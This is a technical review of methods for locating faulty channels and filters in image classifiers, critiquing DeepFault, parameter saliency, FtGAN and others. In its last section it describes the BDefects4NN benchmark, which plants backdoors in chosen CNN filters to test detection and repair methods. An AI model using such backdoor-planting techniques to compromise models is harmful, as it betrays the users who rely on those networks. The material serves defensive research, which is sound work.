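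In an invented test with 10 failing and 90 passing images, unit P is active on 8 failing images and 18 passing ones. Its rates are 0.8 and 0.2, so its Tarantula score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. Its Ochiai score is 8 / √(10 · 26), or about 0.50. Two other units show how the formulas differ:

| Unit | Active on failing images | Active on passing images | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
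| P | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 25.6 |
| Q | 2 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| R | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 11.1 |

Tarantula ranks Q first, although Q is active on only two images. D* ranks R above Q, although R is active on every image and so doesn't help the developer find the fault.

None of the formulas corrects for the number of units tested. Suppose 25,000 channels are each active on a random 1% of images. About 970 of them would be active on at least one failing image and no passing ones, which would give them a perfect Tarantula score. Unit P's result could also be due to chance. If each of the 25,000 channels were active on a random 26 of the 100 images, about six would be active on 8 or more of the 10 failures.

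The yes-or-no counts also miss some kinds of fault. A channel that is active on every image, but twice as strongly on the failing ones, gets the same scores as R. A channel that is inactive when it should respond gets a low suspicion score. If it is active on 20% of failing images and 80% of passing ones, its Tarantula score is only 0.2.

A channel has a whole grid of activations, so we need a rule for deciding from the grid whether the channel is active. Eniser and colleagues count a neuron as active above a predefined threshold, but they don't state its value or explain how to apply it to a grid. Suppose one position in a 14-by-14 grid has an activation of 9.8 and the other 195 have zero. The maximum is 9.8 but the average is 0.05, so with a threshold of 0.1 the channel is active by its maximum and inactive by its average. A threshold of zero would be worse, because a single positive position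 would make the channel active, and many channels would look like R. It may be better to give each channel its own threshold, such as the level that its average exceeds on 10% of the reference images.

### What the DeepFault experiments show

Eniser and colleagues tested DeepFault by trying to provoke new errors. They started with correctly classified images and calculated how each pixel should change to raise the activations of the neurons DeepFault rated most suspicious. They averaged these changes across the neurons, shifted each pixel in the resulting direction by at most 10% of the pixel range, and measured how many of the altered images the network still classified correctly. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons from a similar mix of layers.

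The experiments used six small networks. Three classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and are fully connected, so they have no channels. The other three are convolutional and classify the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, with accuracies between 70% and 76%.

With ten suspicious neurons in the first digit network, accuracy on the altered images was 23% for Tarantula, 20% for Ochiai and 23% for D*, compared with 75% for random neurons. In the first CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 20% for Tarantula and 16% for Ochiai, but 90% for D*, which provoked fewer errors than random neurons did (79%). In the largest CIFAR-10 network, Ochiai (88%) barely differed from random neurons (91%). Eniser and colleagues conclude that no formula is best in all cases.

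These results show that raising the activation of suspicious neurons can cause errors, but not that those neurons caused the original errors. A healthy neuron could pass the same test if it is important enough. The more a snow channel counts towards "ski resort", the more easily a change that excites it will make the network label a house as a ski resort. Random neurons are a weak comparison because many of them have little influence on any class. A better comparison would be neurons with low suspiciousness scores but the same influence on the output.

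The averaging may also favour the suspicious neurons, because their activations tend to rise together. In the digit networks, images designed to raise only the top neuron on the Tarantula list also raised 78% of the top ten. Raising random neurons is more likely to require conflicting pixel changes, which partly cancel when averaged. This would explain why accuracy in the first digit network was higher on images altered to raise ten random neurons (75%) than on images altered to raise one (59%).

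### Suspicious pathways

A channel may behave abnormally only because an earlier channel passed it a wrong value. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) therefore looks for a chain of suspicious neurons through all the layers.

For each test image, the method uses relevance propagation to measure how much each neuron contributed to the predicted class. In every layer, it marks as critical the smallest group of neurons whose relevance adds up to more than 70% of the class score. It then counts activity as DeepFault does, but only for critical neurons, and ranks the neurons within each layer. The top neurons from each layer form the suspicious pathway. The ranking therefore takes into account each neuron's contribution to the prediction, which DeepFault's ranking does not.

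They score the neurons with Tarantula, Ochiai and a third formula, Barinel:

Barinel = 1 − ap / (af + ap)

This is the share of a neuron's active images that are failures, which is 0.31 for unit P. They take similar results from different formulas as support for the method, but some of the agreement follows from the algebra of the formulas. Tarantula and Barinel always rank neurons in the same order when the total number of failing images and the total number of passing images are the same for every neuron, as they are in DeepFault. In their tests of DeepFault, the two formulas give identical accuracies throughout.

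The pathway method has a more serious problem, which is that its counts of inactive critical neurons are always zero. Its networks use ReLU, and a neuron counts as active if its output is above zero. A neuron with zero output has no relevance, so every critical neuron is active. Ochiai then becomes the square root of Barinel, which gives the same ranking, and the results for the two formulas are nearly identical. Tarantula becomes 0.5 for every neuron that is critical on both failing and passing images, so its choice among those neurons is arbitrary if the program counts as the paper describes.

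Even so, Tarantula produced the main reported result, a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai. The rate is the share of misclassified generated images that activate the suspicious pathway. Since Hashemifar and colleagues generate the images to activate that pathway, a high rate shows that the image generation worked, but not that the pathway contains a fault. In the largest CIFAR-10 network, DeepFault with Ochiai scored 100%, but the network misclassified fewer than 1% of the generated images, so the score is based on only a few dozen images.

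Accuracy on the altered images is more informative. The pathway method of Hashemifar and colleagues generates these images by raising the activation of suspicious neurons one layer at a time while keeping those in earlier layers active. In the largest CIFAR-10 network, with Tarantula and ten neurons, accuracy was 41% on the pathway method's images and 93% on DeepFault's. But the pathway method takes ten neurons from every layer, while DeepFault takes ten from the whole network. The pathway method's altered digits were also about twice as far from the originals as DeepFault's, so larger changes may explain part of its advantage on digits. With only one neuron, DeepFault caused more errors in the first digit network, where accuracy was 38% on its images and 48% on the pathway method's.

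The same experiments raise doubts about the original DeepFault results. Hashemifar and colleagues measured 68% accuracy on altered images for the first digit network, with Ochiai and ten neurons, where Eniser and colleagues had reported 20%. The two networks have the same layout and accuracy, but the later test used all 9,631 correctly classified images instead of 100.

### Generated tests of a single channel

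Test images may not include the conditions under which a channel causes misclassification. To cover these conditions, Choi and colleagues generate images with FtGAN, an image generator that they train separately for each channel. FtGAN takes an existing image and a requested intensity, which is the sum of the activations in the channel's grid. The requested intensity is between about a third and three times the original.

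During training, a second network checks whether the generated images look real. Training also penalizes the generator if it misses the requested intensity, changes the layer's other channels, or fails to reproduce the original image when the requested intensity equals the original. The result is a series of similar, realistic images in which one channel's intensity gradually rises or falls.

They then score how unexpected the network's computation is. Their reference is not the normal level of a channel but the normal relationship between channels. In each layer, they find the 5% of channel pairs with the highest correlations on training images of one class. They recompute these correlations on the generated images of that class and add up the changes:

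unexpectedness = sum over pairs (i,j) of |correlation in training images − correlation in generated images|

If two channels normally have a correlation of 0.9, but only 0.3 in the generated images, the pair adds 0.6 to the score. A channel can therefore score high even if its own activation is within the usual range. However, the generator learns to change one channel while holding the others still, which would weaken the correlations. A healthy channel that normally correlates strongly with many others might score high for this reason alone. Choi and colleagues claim only that the score helps to find deviant channels, not that it measures inconsistency accurately.

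Choi and colleagues tested the method by training two networks on digits, some with deliberately wrong labels. One network's training data included thickened digits, all labelled "0", and the other's included swollen digits, also all labelled "0". Both networks classified 99% of normal digits correctly, but only 2% of the thickened digits and 1% of the swollen ones. The researchers tested 20 channels in each network. The channel they identified as defective ranked second in the network trained on thickened digits and fourth in the one trained on swollen digits. It ranked third of 40 in a VGG-16 that they had trained to identify anyone with green hair as one particular person.

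The table gives the share of generated images that each network misclassified, for two ranges of the channel's intensity relative to the original image:

| Planted fault | Rank of the channel | Errors at 0.9 to 2 times | Errors at 0.4 to 4.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened digits | 2 of 20 | 31.8% | 89.0% |
| Swollen digits | 4 of 20 | 16.8% | 90.2% |
| Green hair | 3 of 40 | 56.7% | 89.4% |

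The narrower range is stronger evidence, because extreme changes to any channel might cause errors. The rates cover only the channels that Choi and colleagues had already judged defective, so they don't show how often changes to ordinary channels cause errors.

In the face network trained to misidentify pale faces, the five channels with the highest unexpectedness scores all pushed predictions towards the one person the network had learned to associate with pale skin. For one of the pale-skin channels, 60% of the wrong predictions were that person, compared with 20% to 30% for three of the others. Channels with low scores showed no such bias. This links the high-scoring channels to the planted fault and not just to errors in general.

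Choi and colleagues report that the defective channel was among the top five in every experiment, but they identified it by examining the top five closely and picking the most defective one. They also knew which fault they had planted, which makes it easier to recognize a channel for pale skin or swollen digits. They planted the fault in the training labels rather than in a chosen channel, so nobody knows which channels carry it. In the swollen-digit network, raising two channels together sometimes produced more visible swelling and more errors than raising either alone, which suggests that the fault involved several channels.

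The method also found problems that nobody had planted. In one face network, images generated to vary a face-colour channel had pinker skin, and the network stopped labelling some young people as young. In a published network for autonomous driving, varying certain channels produced worn centre lines, different road textures or changed colour tones, and the network made wrong steering decisions. Knowing that these conditions cause errors is useful, whether or not the channels that led to them are faulty.

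FtGAN can only produce variations that it learned from the training images, so it can't reveal failures under conditions missing from those images. Adapting the generator to one channel also takes about an hour for face images on a single graphics processor. At that rate, covering the 4,224 filters of VGG-16 would take 176 days. Choi and colleagues therefore test only 20 to 60 channels per network, chosen so that every other channel correlates with at least one of them. They count the other channels as indirectly tested, but a correlation on ordinary images does not guarantee that two channels have the same fault.

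## Does changing the filters a mistake implicates correct the mistake?

DeepFault's tests provoke new errors. A more direct test is to change the filters that a method implicates in each of the network's existing errors and count how many errors disappear. Levin and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50, using more than 10,000 photographs that it misclassifies in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes.

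### Scoring filters by their gradients

Their score, which they call parameter saliency, measures how sensitive the loss is to a filter's weights. For one image and its true label, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, drop the signs and average the results over each filter:

raw score(k) = average over the weights θ of filter k of |∂loss/∂θ|

The saliency is the number of standard deviations by which this raw score exceeds the filter's mean raw score on the whole validation set.

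For example, a filter with three weights whose gradients are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1 has a raw score of 0.3. If its raw scores on the validation set have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its saliency is 4.

Raw scores are much higher in early layers, so without the standardization, much the same early filters would rank highest for every image. Levin and colleagues suggest three reasons for the higher early scores: early filters respond to edges and textures that occur in almost every image, early layers have fewer filters, so each does a larger share of the processing, and an early filter's effects build up through the network.

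Unlike a contribution, saliency has no sign. In the four-channel example, if there are only two classes, the loss gradients for the activations are proportional to −0.1, −0.7, 1.0 and −0.1. If the four filters also receive the same input and are active everywhere, their raw scores are in the ratio 0.1 : 0.7 : 1.0 : 0.1. Channels 3 and 2 therefore rank highest, although they have opposite effects on the loss. Switching off channel 3 corrects the error, but switching off channel 2 raises the wrong class's margin from 0.85 to 1.2.

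Saliency also requires the true label, because the loss does. A developer can compute contributions to the predicted class without a label. The ReLU passes back no gradient where its output is zero, so a filter whose output after the ReLU is zero at every position has a raw score of zero, even if the missing activation caused the error.

Levin and colleagues found that saliency is higher on average for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, and they take this as evidence that salient filters are malfunctioning. But the loss gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p(true), where p(true) is the probability the network assigns to the true class, so nearly every filter will have a higher raw score on a misclassified image, whether or not it is faulty. Only the ranking of filters within one image can help locate a fault.

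### Switching the filters off

For each misclassified image, Levin and colleagues switched off up to 100 of its most salient filters, about 0.4% of the filters in the network. For comparison, they did the same with equal numbers of random filters and of the least salient filters.

| Filters switched off | Confidence in the wrong class | Confidence in the true class | Images corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
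| Most salient | falls by up to 30% | highest at about 20 filters, then declines | at most 12%, at about 30 filters |
| Random | falls by about 7% | rises much more slowly | rises much more slowly |
| Least salient | no effect | no significant effect | some, but far fewer than random |

The ranking clearly finds filters that affect the prediction, but it is less clear that those filters caused the mistake. Changing them lowered confidence in the wrong class, but confidence in the true class rose so little that the plot's scale ends at about 1.5%. Most of the lost confidence must have gone to other classes.

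Levin and colleagues also switched off the most salient filters for correctly classified images, and the network's confidence fell there too. Filters that are important to a prediction would be expected to have this effect whether the prediction is right or wrong, so the 30% drop isn't evidence of a fault.

The number of corrected images is better evidence, but some of those images would have been corrected whichever filters were changed. If a network gives 31% to the wrong class and 30% to the true one, almost any disturbance can reverse the order. This would explain why removing the least salient filters corrected some images without changing the average confidence. The useful figure is how many more images are corrected by changing the salient filters than by changing the same number of random ones.

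Wang and Sato (2023), in *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, offer two explanations for why changing randomly chosen filters can correct mistakes. The first is that a random selection may include some salient filters. However, 100 filters drawn at random from 25,000 would include only 0.4 of the top 100 on average, so this explanation works only if many more than 100 filters are salient. The second is that a filter set to zero contributes equally to every class, which spreads the confidence more evenly across the classes.

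### Why most of the errors remained

Even at the best setting, 88% of the images stayed misclassified. That figure somewhat understates what removal can do, because each setting removes the same number of filters for every image. Some errors may disappear after five removals and return after thirty.

The missing sign is probably a larger reason. If a filter responded too weakly to the right evidence, it needs strengthening, and switching it off does the opposite. A gradient also describes the effect of only small changes, and switching a filter off is a large one. Levin and colleagues tried a smaller change, adding slight random noise to the salient filters' weights, and report similar trends. But random noise is also undirected, so this test doesn't measure how many errors a well-aimed change would correct.

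Some errors may come from the final linear layer, whose weights this method doesn't rank, rather than from the convolutional filters. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* examined 145 errors of a ResNet-18 and assigned 61 to the part that extracts features and 84 to the part that turns features into a class. When the researchers deliberately damaged one part at a time, their method assigned significantly more errors to the damaged part. The counts depend on where the network is divided into parts, and they come from a smaller network and dataset. But if ImageNet errors divide similarly, many of them need a change near the output.

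In other cases, there may be no fault to correct. Levin and colleagues include among their example errors a photograph officially labeled "passenger car" that the network called "locomotive", though they consider the network's answer better.

### Retraining the filters on one image

Levin and colleagues also adjusted the salient filters instead of removing them. For one misclassified image, they computed the loss gradient and moved only the salient filters' weights a single step in the direction that lowers the loss. The adjustment uses the gradient's signs, which the ranking discards, so it can strengthen one filter and weaken another.

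Adjusting the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the network, corrected as large a share of the misclassified images as adjusting every filter. Wang and Sato found that adjusting 25 filters was enough to correct half of them. Removing filters corrected only 12%, which fits the idea that many salient filters need a change in a particular direction.

However, the step uses the image's true label and aims to raise that label's probability, so success on the same image says little about where the fault lies. Salient filters also have an advantage over the alternatives. For a small step, the effect on any image's loss is approximately

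change in loss ≈ −step size · sum over adjusted weights of (gradient on the training image · gradient on the other image)

If the other image is the training image itself, the sum consists of squares, so the loss always falls, and it falls most for the weights with the largest gradients. Levin and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by scaling up the gradients of the random and least salient filters so that every group of weights moved the same distance. But moving weights with smaller gradients that distance still lowers the loss less. If the random filters' gradients are a quarter as large, the loss falls only about a quarter as much.

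The effect on other images is more informative, because a change that merely fit one image would not correct others. For each training image, the researchers searched ImageNet-v2, a separately collected test set, for the ten misclassified images with the most similar saliency scores, and checked whether the same step corrected those too. Adjusting the salient filters corrected more of these images, and raised the network's confidence in their true classes more, than adjusting random filters or the least salient ones. A change to a few filters can therefore correct several errors of the same kind.

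How the neighbours were chosen limits what we can conclude from this, because opposite errors have similar saliency. Suppose the network divides nearly all its confidence between "great Pyrenees" and "kuvasz". The gradients for a great Pyrenees mistaken for a kuvasz then point in the opposite direction from those for a kuvasz mistaken for a great Pyrenees, but saliency ignores the signs, so the two patterns look the same. Levin and colleagues found that most neighbours of an error involve the same two classes, sometimes in reverse order.

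A step that corrects the mislabelled great Pyrenees would tend to worsen the reverse error. The reported averages combine both kinds of neighbour, so they may hide a large benefit for one kind and harm to the other.

The step might also work just by making the network favour "great Pyrenees" in general. That would correct other great Pyrenees labelled as kuvaszes, but it would also turn some correctly labelled kuvaszes into errors. The neighbour test includes only misclassified images, so it can't detect these new errors. Levin and colleagues mention that their adjustments introduced new errors but do not say how many. Without that number, we can't tell from the test whether the step repaired a filter or just made the network favour one class over the other.

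As the paper emphasizes, the adjustment doesn't use the neighbours' labels, but finding the neighbours requires them, because saliency is computed from the true label. A developer can therefore use the method to group known errors, but not to find similar errors among new, unlabelled photographs.

Grouping images by saliency is useful in itself. When Levin and colleagues looked for neighbours by the activations of a late layer, they found photographs with a similar layout, most of which the network had classified correctly. When they used saliency, only 10.8% of a misclassified image's ten nearest neighbours were correctly classified, compared with 89.0% for a correctly classified image. Much of that gap is probably due to gradients being larger overall for errors. The photographs in a group also share pairs of classes and visual features, such as dogs with hidden legs, which is better evidence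 that the grouping reflects something about the type of error.

### A shark mistaken for a killer whale

To find out what in a photograph drives the salient filters, Levin and colleagues carried the calculation back to the pixels. They made a copy of the image's list of saliency scores and multiplied the ten highest by 100. They then computed which pixels, if changed slightly, would most affect the distance between the real list and this exaggerated one:

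pixel importance = |∂ distance(saliency scores, exaggerated scores) / ∂ pixel|

The distance depends only on the relative sizes of the scores, not on their overall level.

In the photograph of the great white shark labelled "killer whale", the important pixels included the seal and the boat, so the researchers masked both and ran the network again.

| Photograph | Great white shark | Killer whale |
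|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.07% | 78.36% |
| Seal masked | 11.83% | 53.47% |
| Seal and boat masked | 43.93% | 24.24% |
| Larger area masked | 58.73% | 12.88% |

The network's answer of "killer whale" depended on the boat as well as the seal, and masking the seal alone did not correct it. When Levin and colleagues masked parts of the picture that the method had not highlighted, such as a person or some of the water, the network's confidence in "killer whale" rose. They suggest that the network may have learned to associate sea creatures next to man-made structures with killer whales, and note that ImageNet's photographs of killer whales often contain structures that look like the boat.

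They tested this by pasting the seal and the boat into 40 other photographs of great white sharks that the network had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by an average of 3.75%. This is consistent with their explanation, but the effect is small compared with the fall from 78.36% to 24.24% in the original photograph. Something else in that photograph must have made the network susceptible. Pasting in an unrelated object of the same size would have shown how much of the rise came from covering part of the picture.

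These experiments change the image, not the filters, so they link the error more firmly to the seal and the boat than to the ten filters. As evidence for the filters' role, Levin and colleagues report that the ten saliency scores fell by about 80% as they masked more of the picture. But the scores would have fallen anyway as the network became more confident in the true class. Between the original image and the largest mask, 1 − p(true) fell from 0.96 to 0.41, which would reduce a typical raw score by about 57%. Standardization makes the drop look even larger. If a filter has a raw score of 4, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a 57% reduction lowers its raw score to 1.72 and its saliency from 6 to 1.44, a fall of 76%. The 80% drop would be stronger evidence if other filters had shown a clearly smaller one.

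A larger masking experiment supports the method as a way to find misleading objects. Levin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training images and examined its errors on the other half. They masked the most important pixels outside the box around the labelled object. On average, this significantly raised confidence in the true class and lowered it in the wrong class (p < 0.05 for both). Masking the same number of random pixels outside the box had no significant effect on either. They don't report the size of the changes, so the average benefit could be much smaller than for the shark.

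They also illustrate several types of error, including a dalmatian labelled "soccer ball" in a picture that contains both, and a junco mistaken for a house finch because of the background. They selected these examples from cases in which masking 5% of the pixels raised confidence in the true class by at least 25%. The examples show successful diagnoses, but not how often the method produces them. In other photographs, the important pixels covered the labelled object, and masking them reduced confidence in the true class.

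### A simpler rule that corrects more errors

Wang and Sato repeated the removal and adjustment tests on ResNet-50 with the original ranking and one of their own. The two rankings performed almost identically. Switching off 50 filters reduced confidence in the wrong class by 25%, and the share of corrected images reached 12%, in line with the original study.

They then tried a much cruder rule, which selects the filters with the largest gradients from only the network's last group of convolutional layers. This group contains 9,216 of the 22,720 filters they count. Adjusting the selected filters by one step beat both rankings by 5 to 10% on every measure. A filter close to the output can easily change the answer, even if the problem began earlier, so correcting an error by adjusting a filter is weak evidence that the error started there.

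The original ranking also favours the last group, which supplied 73.6% of its top 25 filters. Wang and Sato consider this a bias. They think it arises because the raw scores don't follow a normal distribution, so the same saliency can be very rare for one filter and fairly common for another.

Their alternative ranks each filter by how rarely its raw score gets as high as it did on the failing image. To estimate this, they take the highest 10% of the filter's scores on the validation set and fit a curve to them:

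probability(raw score > T + x) ≈ 0.1 · (1 + βx/α)^(−1/β)

T is the level that the filter exceeds on 10% of the images, x is the distance above T, and α and β are fitted separately for each filter. The filter with the lowest probability ranks first. Of the top 25 filters in this ranking, 50.8% came from the last group.

On ImageNet, this made no practical difference, so they designed a case in which the early filters clearly needed to change. They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST, which has white digits on a black background, and tested it on SVHN, which has photographed house numbers with varied colours, fonts and backgrounds. Training only on MNIST doesn't push a network to learn filters for such images.

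| Result on house numbers | Original ranking | Wang and Sato's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 filters that come from the last group | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| Largest fall in confidence in the wrong class after adjustment | 2% | 6% |

Adjusting only the last group, which had worked best on ImageNet, changed almost nothing. The two rankings had looked equally good on ImageNet, but one largely missed the early layers when they needed to change. Even the better result is a modest improvement, and because nobody knows exactly which early filters were inadequate, the experiment can't check the rankings against faults in known locations.

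Wang and Sato's explanation of the bias is incomplete. They attribute it to the larger gradients of early layers, which have larger standard deviations and so produce smaller scores after division. But a difference in scale alone could not produce the bias, because multiplying all of a filter's raw scores by ten would also multiply their mean and standard deviation by ten, leaving the filter's saliency unchanged. A difference in the shape of the distributions, such as more frequent extreme values in early layers, could produce it.

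*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) also uses gradients to choose what to retrain, but it identifies whole layers, rather than individual filters, as responsible for specific errors. Its subtitle describes the outcome as "an Exhaustive Negative Result on Surgical Layer Selection", which is another reason not to assume that the part of a network with the largest gradients is the best part to retrain.

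### What responsibility would require

Levin and colleagues conclude that the salient filters are "indeed responsible for misclassification". If that means changing the filters corrects the mistake, their tests support it for a minority of errors when they remove the filters, and for many more when they adjust them. The tests don't establish that the filters contributed to the mistakes, because saliency has no sign. They also don't establish that the filters are defective, because Levin and colleagues don't report how many correct predictions became wrong after the changes.

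The more recent *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires both that activating a set of filters produces the behaviour (sufficiency) and that removing them disrupts it (necessity). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers chose eight filters associated with a target class and multiplied their activations by 30, 50 or 70. This changed the prediction to the target class in 76.3% of 270 trials, compared with 6.7% for eight random filters. Removing the filters associated with a class also disrupted the network's correct classifications of that class.

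These filters pass both tests without being faulty, because they normally help recognize a class, and activations 30 to 70 times their usual level are far outside anything a photograph would produce. Passing both tests would therefore show that a set of filters can cause an error, but showing a defect requires a further comparison. For the two dog breeds, a developer could choose filters using half of the mislabelled great Pyrenees images, adjust those filters, and compare the number of corrections in the other half with the number of new errors among both breeds. As with DeepFault, the control should be filters with similar influence, not random ones.

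## Do localization methods find channels known to be faulty?

The tests described so far measure the effect of changing a ranking's top channels, but they can't show whether those channels were at fault. In BDefects4NN, the faulty filters are known because the backdoors were planted. Xiao and colleagues compared these filters with the ones that six localization methods selected.

### Building the answer key

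The benchmark covers four networks (VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34), three datasets (CIFAR-10, the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, and the traffic signs of GTSRB) and four kinds of attack. In three of the attacks, the researchers retrained only the chosen filters and the final classification layer. In the fourth, they trained a small separate network to detect the trigger and replaced the chosen filters with this network, which had no connections to the rest of the model.

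The researchers ranked the filters in each layer by how much they contribute to normal predictions, then worked down the ranking in slices so that both important and unimportant filters were selected. Each slice contained one or two filters per layer, or 5%, 10% or 20% of every layer. This produced 55 sets of filters for each of the 48 combinations of network, dataset and attack, or 2,640 attempts in total.

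An attack's success rate is the share of images with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. Xiao and colleagues kept a network only if switching off the chosen filters reduced this rate by more than 50 percentage points, and 1,654 networks (63%) passed. In the others, either the attack worked poorly or it didn't depend enough on the chosen filters. The benchmark therefore contains only networks whose fault is concentrated in the filters the researchers chose.

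In the networks they kept, the attacks succeeded 99.28% of the time on average. Switching off the planted filters reduced the success rate by 88.79 points and accuracy on ordinary images by 10.07 points, so these filters carry the backdoor. They may not carry all of it, because three of the attacks also changed the final layer, which the lists leave out.

Accuracy on ordinary images also fell as the planted sets grew. On CIFAR-10, the VGG-16 networks averaged 91.27% with the smallest sets and 59.48% with the largest. A real attacker would want to avoid such an obvious loss, so the largest sets are less realistic.

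### Six ways to choose suspects

Each method could use 5% of the training images, all without triggers.

- Fine-Pruning (FP) suspects the channels that are least active on ordinary images.
- Neural Cleanse (NC) reconstructs a likely trigger and suspects the channels whose activations rise most when it appears.
- Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) searches for harmful changes to the filters' weights and suspects the filters that are most sensitive to them.
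- Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) uses no images. It calculates from a filter's weights how strongly the channel's output could react to a change in its input, and suspects the filters with the highest values.
- deepmufl makes many copies of the network, each with a small alteration, and scores the filters by how the copies perform on test images.
- SLICER suspects the filters that contribute least to predictions on ordinary images.

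Two of these methods are adaptations. Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues designed deepmufl to find the faulty layer in a badly built network (*Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*), and it ranked the right layer first for 53 of 109 bugs. Xiao and colleagues implemented SLICER themselves to test a common idea from earlier work that unimportant neurons are the faulty ones.

DeepFault and parameter saliency compare real failing images with correctly classified ones. None of the six methods does this, because a developer who is unaware of a backdoor has no failing images. The results therefore don't show how well DeepFault and parameter saliency would find the planted filters. Researchers could test this, since BDefects4NN's *Database Organization* lists test images with triggers alongside the networks and their faulty filters.

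### How much the selections overlapped

The usual measure of overlap between two lists is the Jaccard index, the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If 10 channels are faulty and a method selects 10 channels, 3 of them faulty, the two lists contain 17 different channels in total, and the index is 3/17, or about 18%.

Xiao and colleagues use a weighted version, the WJI, because some planted filters do more for the backdoor than others:

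WJI = (total weight of the planted filters found) · (number of planted filters) / (number of filters on either list)

A filter's weight is its share of the planted set's total contribution when the trigger is present, so the weights add up to 1. If the ten faulty channels contribute equally, the WJI is also 3/17, or 18%. It rises to 0.5 · 10/17, or 29%, if the three channels the method found account for half of the contribution, and falls to 6% if they account for a tenth.

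The table shows the average WJI on CIFAR-10, in percent, for each size of planted set. The last row gives the approximate score for choosing the right number of filters in each layer at random.

| Method | One or two per layer | 5% | 10% | 20% | Average | Seconds per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 81.8 | 39.1 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 6 |
| ANP | 34.3 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 34.2 | 36.1 | 389 |
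| SLICER | 4.6 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 2,474 |
| deepmufl | 4.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 13.6 | 7.2 | 22,830 |
| NC | 12.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 716 |
| FP | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Random choice | under 1 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 11.1 | about 5 | |

The average over all six methods is 17.64%, which is close to finding three of ten faulty channels in ten attempts. This average includes two methods, FP and NC, that could not score high because they search only the layer before the output, while the planted filters are spread over every layer. Even a perfect choice within one layer scores no more than that layer's share of the weights. The four methods that search all the layers average 24.4%.

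Xiao and colleagues also set those four methods to select exactly as many filters in each layer as the planted set contained, a number that a developer wouldn't know. Even with this help, deepmufl took more than six hours per network and was barely better than chance for all but the smallest sets.

CLP found most of the smallest planted sets but did much worse on larger ones. A likely reason is that a backdoor carried by only one or two filters per layer needs unusually strong weights in each, which CLP can detect, while a backdoor spread over a fifth of the layer does not. On three further attacks that Xiao and colleagues tried on VGG-13, with 10% of the filters planted, CLP scored only 7.9%, 7.1% and 2.5%, compared with an average of 26.3% for the original four attacks on that network.

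How well a method does depends on whether the fault matches its assumptions. On ResNet-18 with the smallest sets, SLICER scored about 30 points higher on the attack that substitutes disconnected filters than on a simple attack that retrains existing ones. Disconnected filters contribute nothing to ordinary predictions, and SLICER ranks such filters as the most suspect. This assumption would be a poor guide to the confusion between the two white dog breeds, because the filters at fault there may be important ones, which SLICER would rank near the bottom.

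Xiao and colleagues report that the methods were about 2.21 times as effective on VGG networks as on ResNets. They suggest that the ResNets' skip connections, which carry signals past some layers, help hide the faulty filters. The 2.21 figure appears to be the average of the six methods' ratios, and it is raised by the ratio of 5.4 for NC, a method that scores low on most networks. The average scores are 20.6% for VGG and 14.7% for ResNet. CLP did almost equally well on both.

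### Does better overlap lead to better repair?

After each localization, Xiao and colleagues tried two repairs. Pruning removed the selected filters, and fine-tuning retrained only those filters for ten passes through the small set of ordinary images. They measured the benefit by the drop in the attack's success rate, or ASRD:

ASRD = success rate before repair − success rate after repair

If an attack succeeds on 99% of images with the trigger before the repair and on 60% afterwards, the ASRD is 39 points. On CIFAR-10, the ASRD averaged 39.54 points for pruning and 41.45 for fine-tuning. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 15.29 points with pruning and 10.47 with fine-tuning. In the table, a negative accuracy loss means that accuracy improved.

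| Filters repaired | WJI (%) | ASRD, pruning | Accuracy lost, pruning | ASRD, fine-tuning | Accuracy lost, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP's selection | 41.8 | 65.2 | 29.2 | 90.3 | −1.3 |
| ANP's selection | 36.1 | 85.1 | 16.1 | 85.6 | −0.7 |
| SLICER's selection | 12.5 | 33.0 | 14.0 | 32.6 | −1.4 |
| deepmufl's selection | 7.2 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 34.7 | 15.2 |
| NC's selection | 6.0 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 28.9 |
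| FP's selection | 2.3 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 22.3 |
| The planted filters | 100 | 91.2 | 20.8 | 93.2 | −1.5 |

Methods with better overlap generally led to better repairs, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that accurate localization helps. But methods with the same overlap can lead to different repairs. When 5% of the filters were planted, CLP and ANP both had an overlap of 39.1%. Pruning ANP's selection reduced the attack's success by 92.9 points and accuracy by 4.8, while pruning CLP's reduced them by 79.4 and 16.6. The WJI counts every wrongly selected filter equally, however much the network depends on it.

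Pruning the filters that ANP selected gave better results than pruning exactly the planted filters, which reduced the attack's success by 83.9 points and accuracy by 13.4 points in the same networks. The filters that an attacker changed are therefore not necessarily the best ones to remove. In three of the four attacks, the planted filters began as ordinary ones, and they probably still helped classify clean images.

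With 20% of the filters planted, removing exactly those filters lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 46 points. Fine-tuning them instead reduced the attack's success by 90 points and slightly improved accuracy. The planted filters are therefore defective in the sense that changing their weights corrects the errors without comparable harm, though the results of removal alone would have suggested otherwise.

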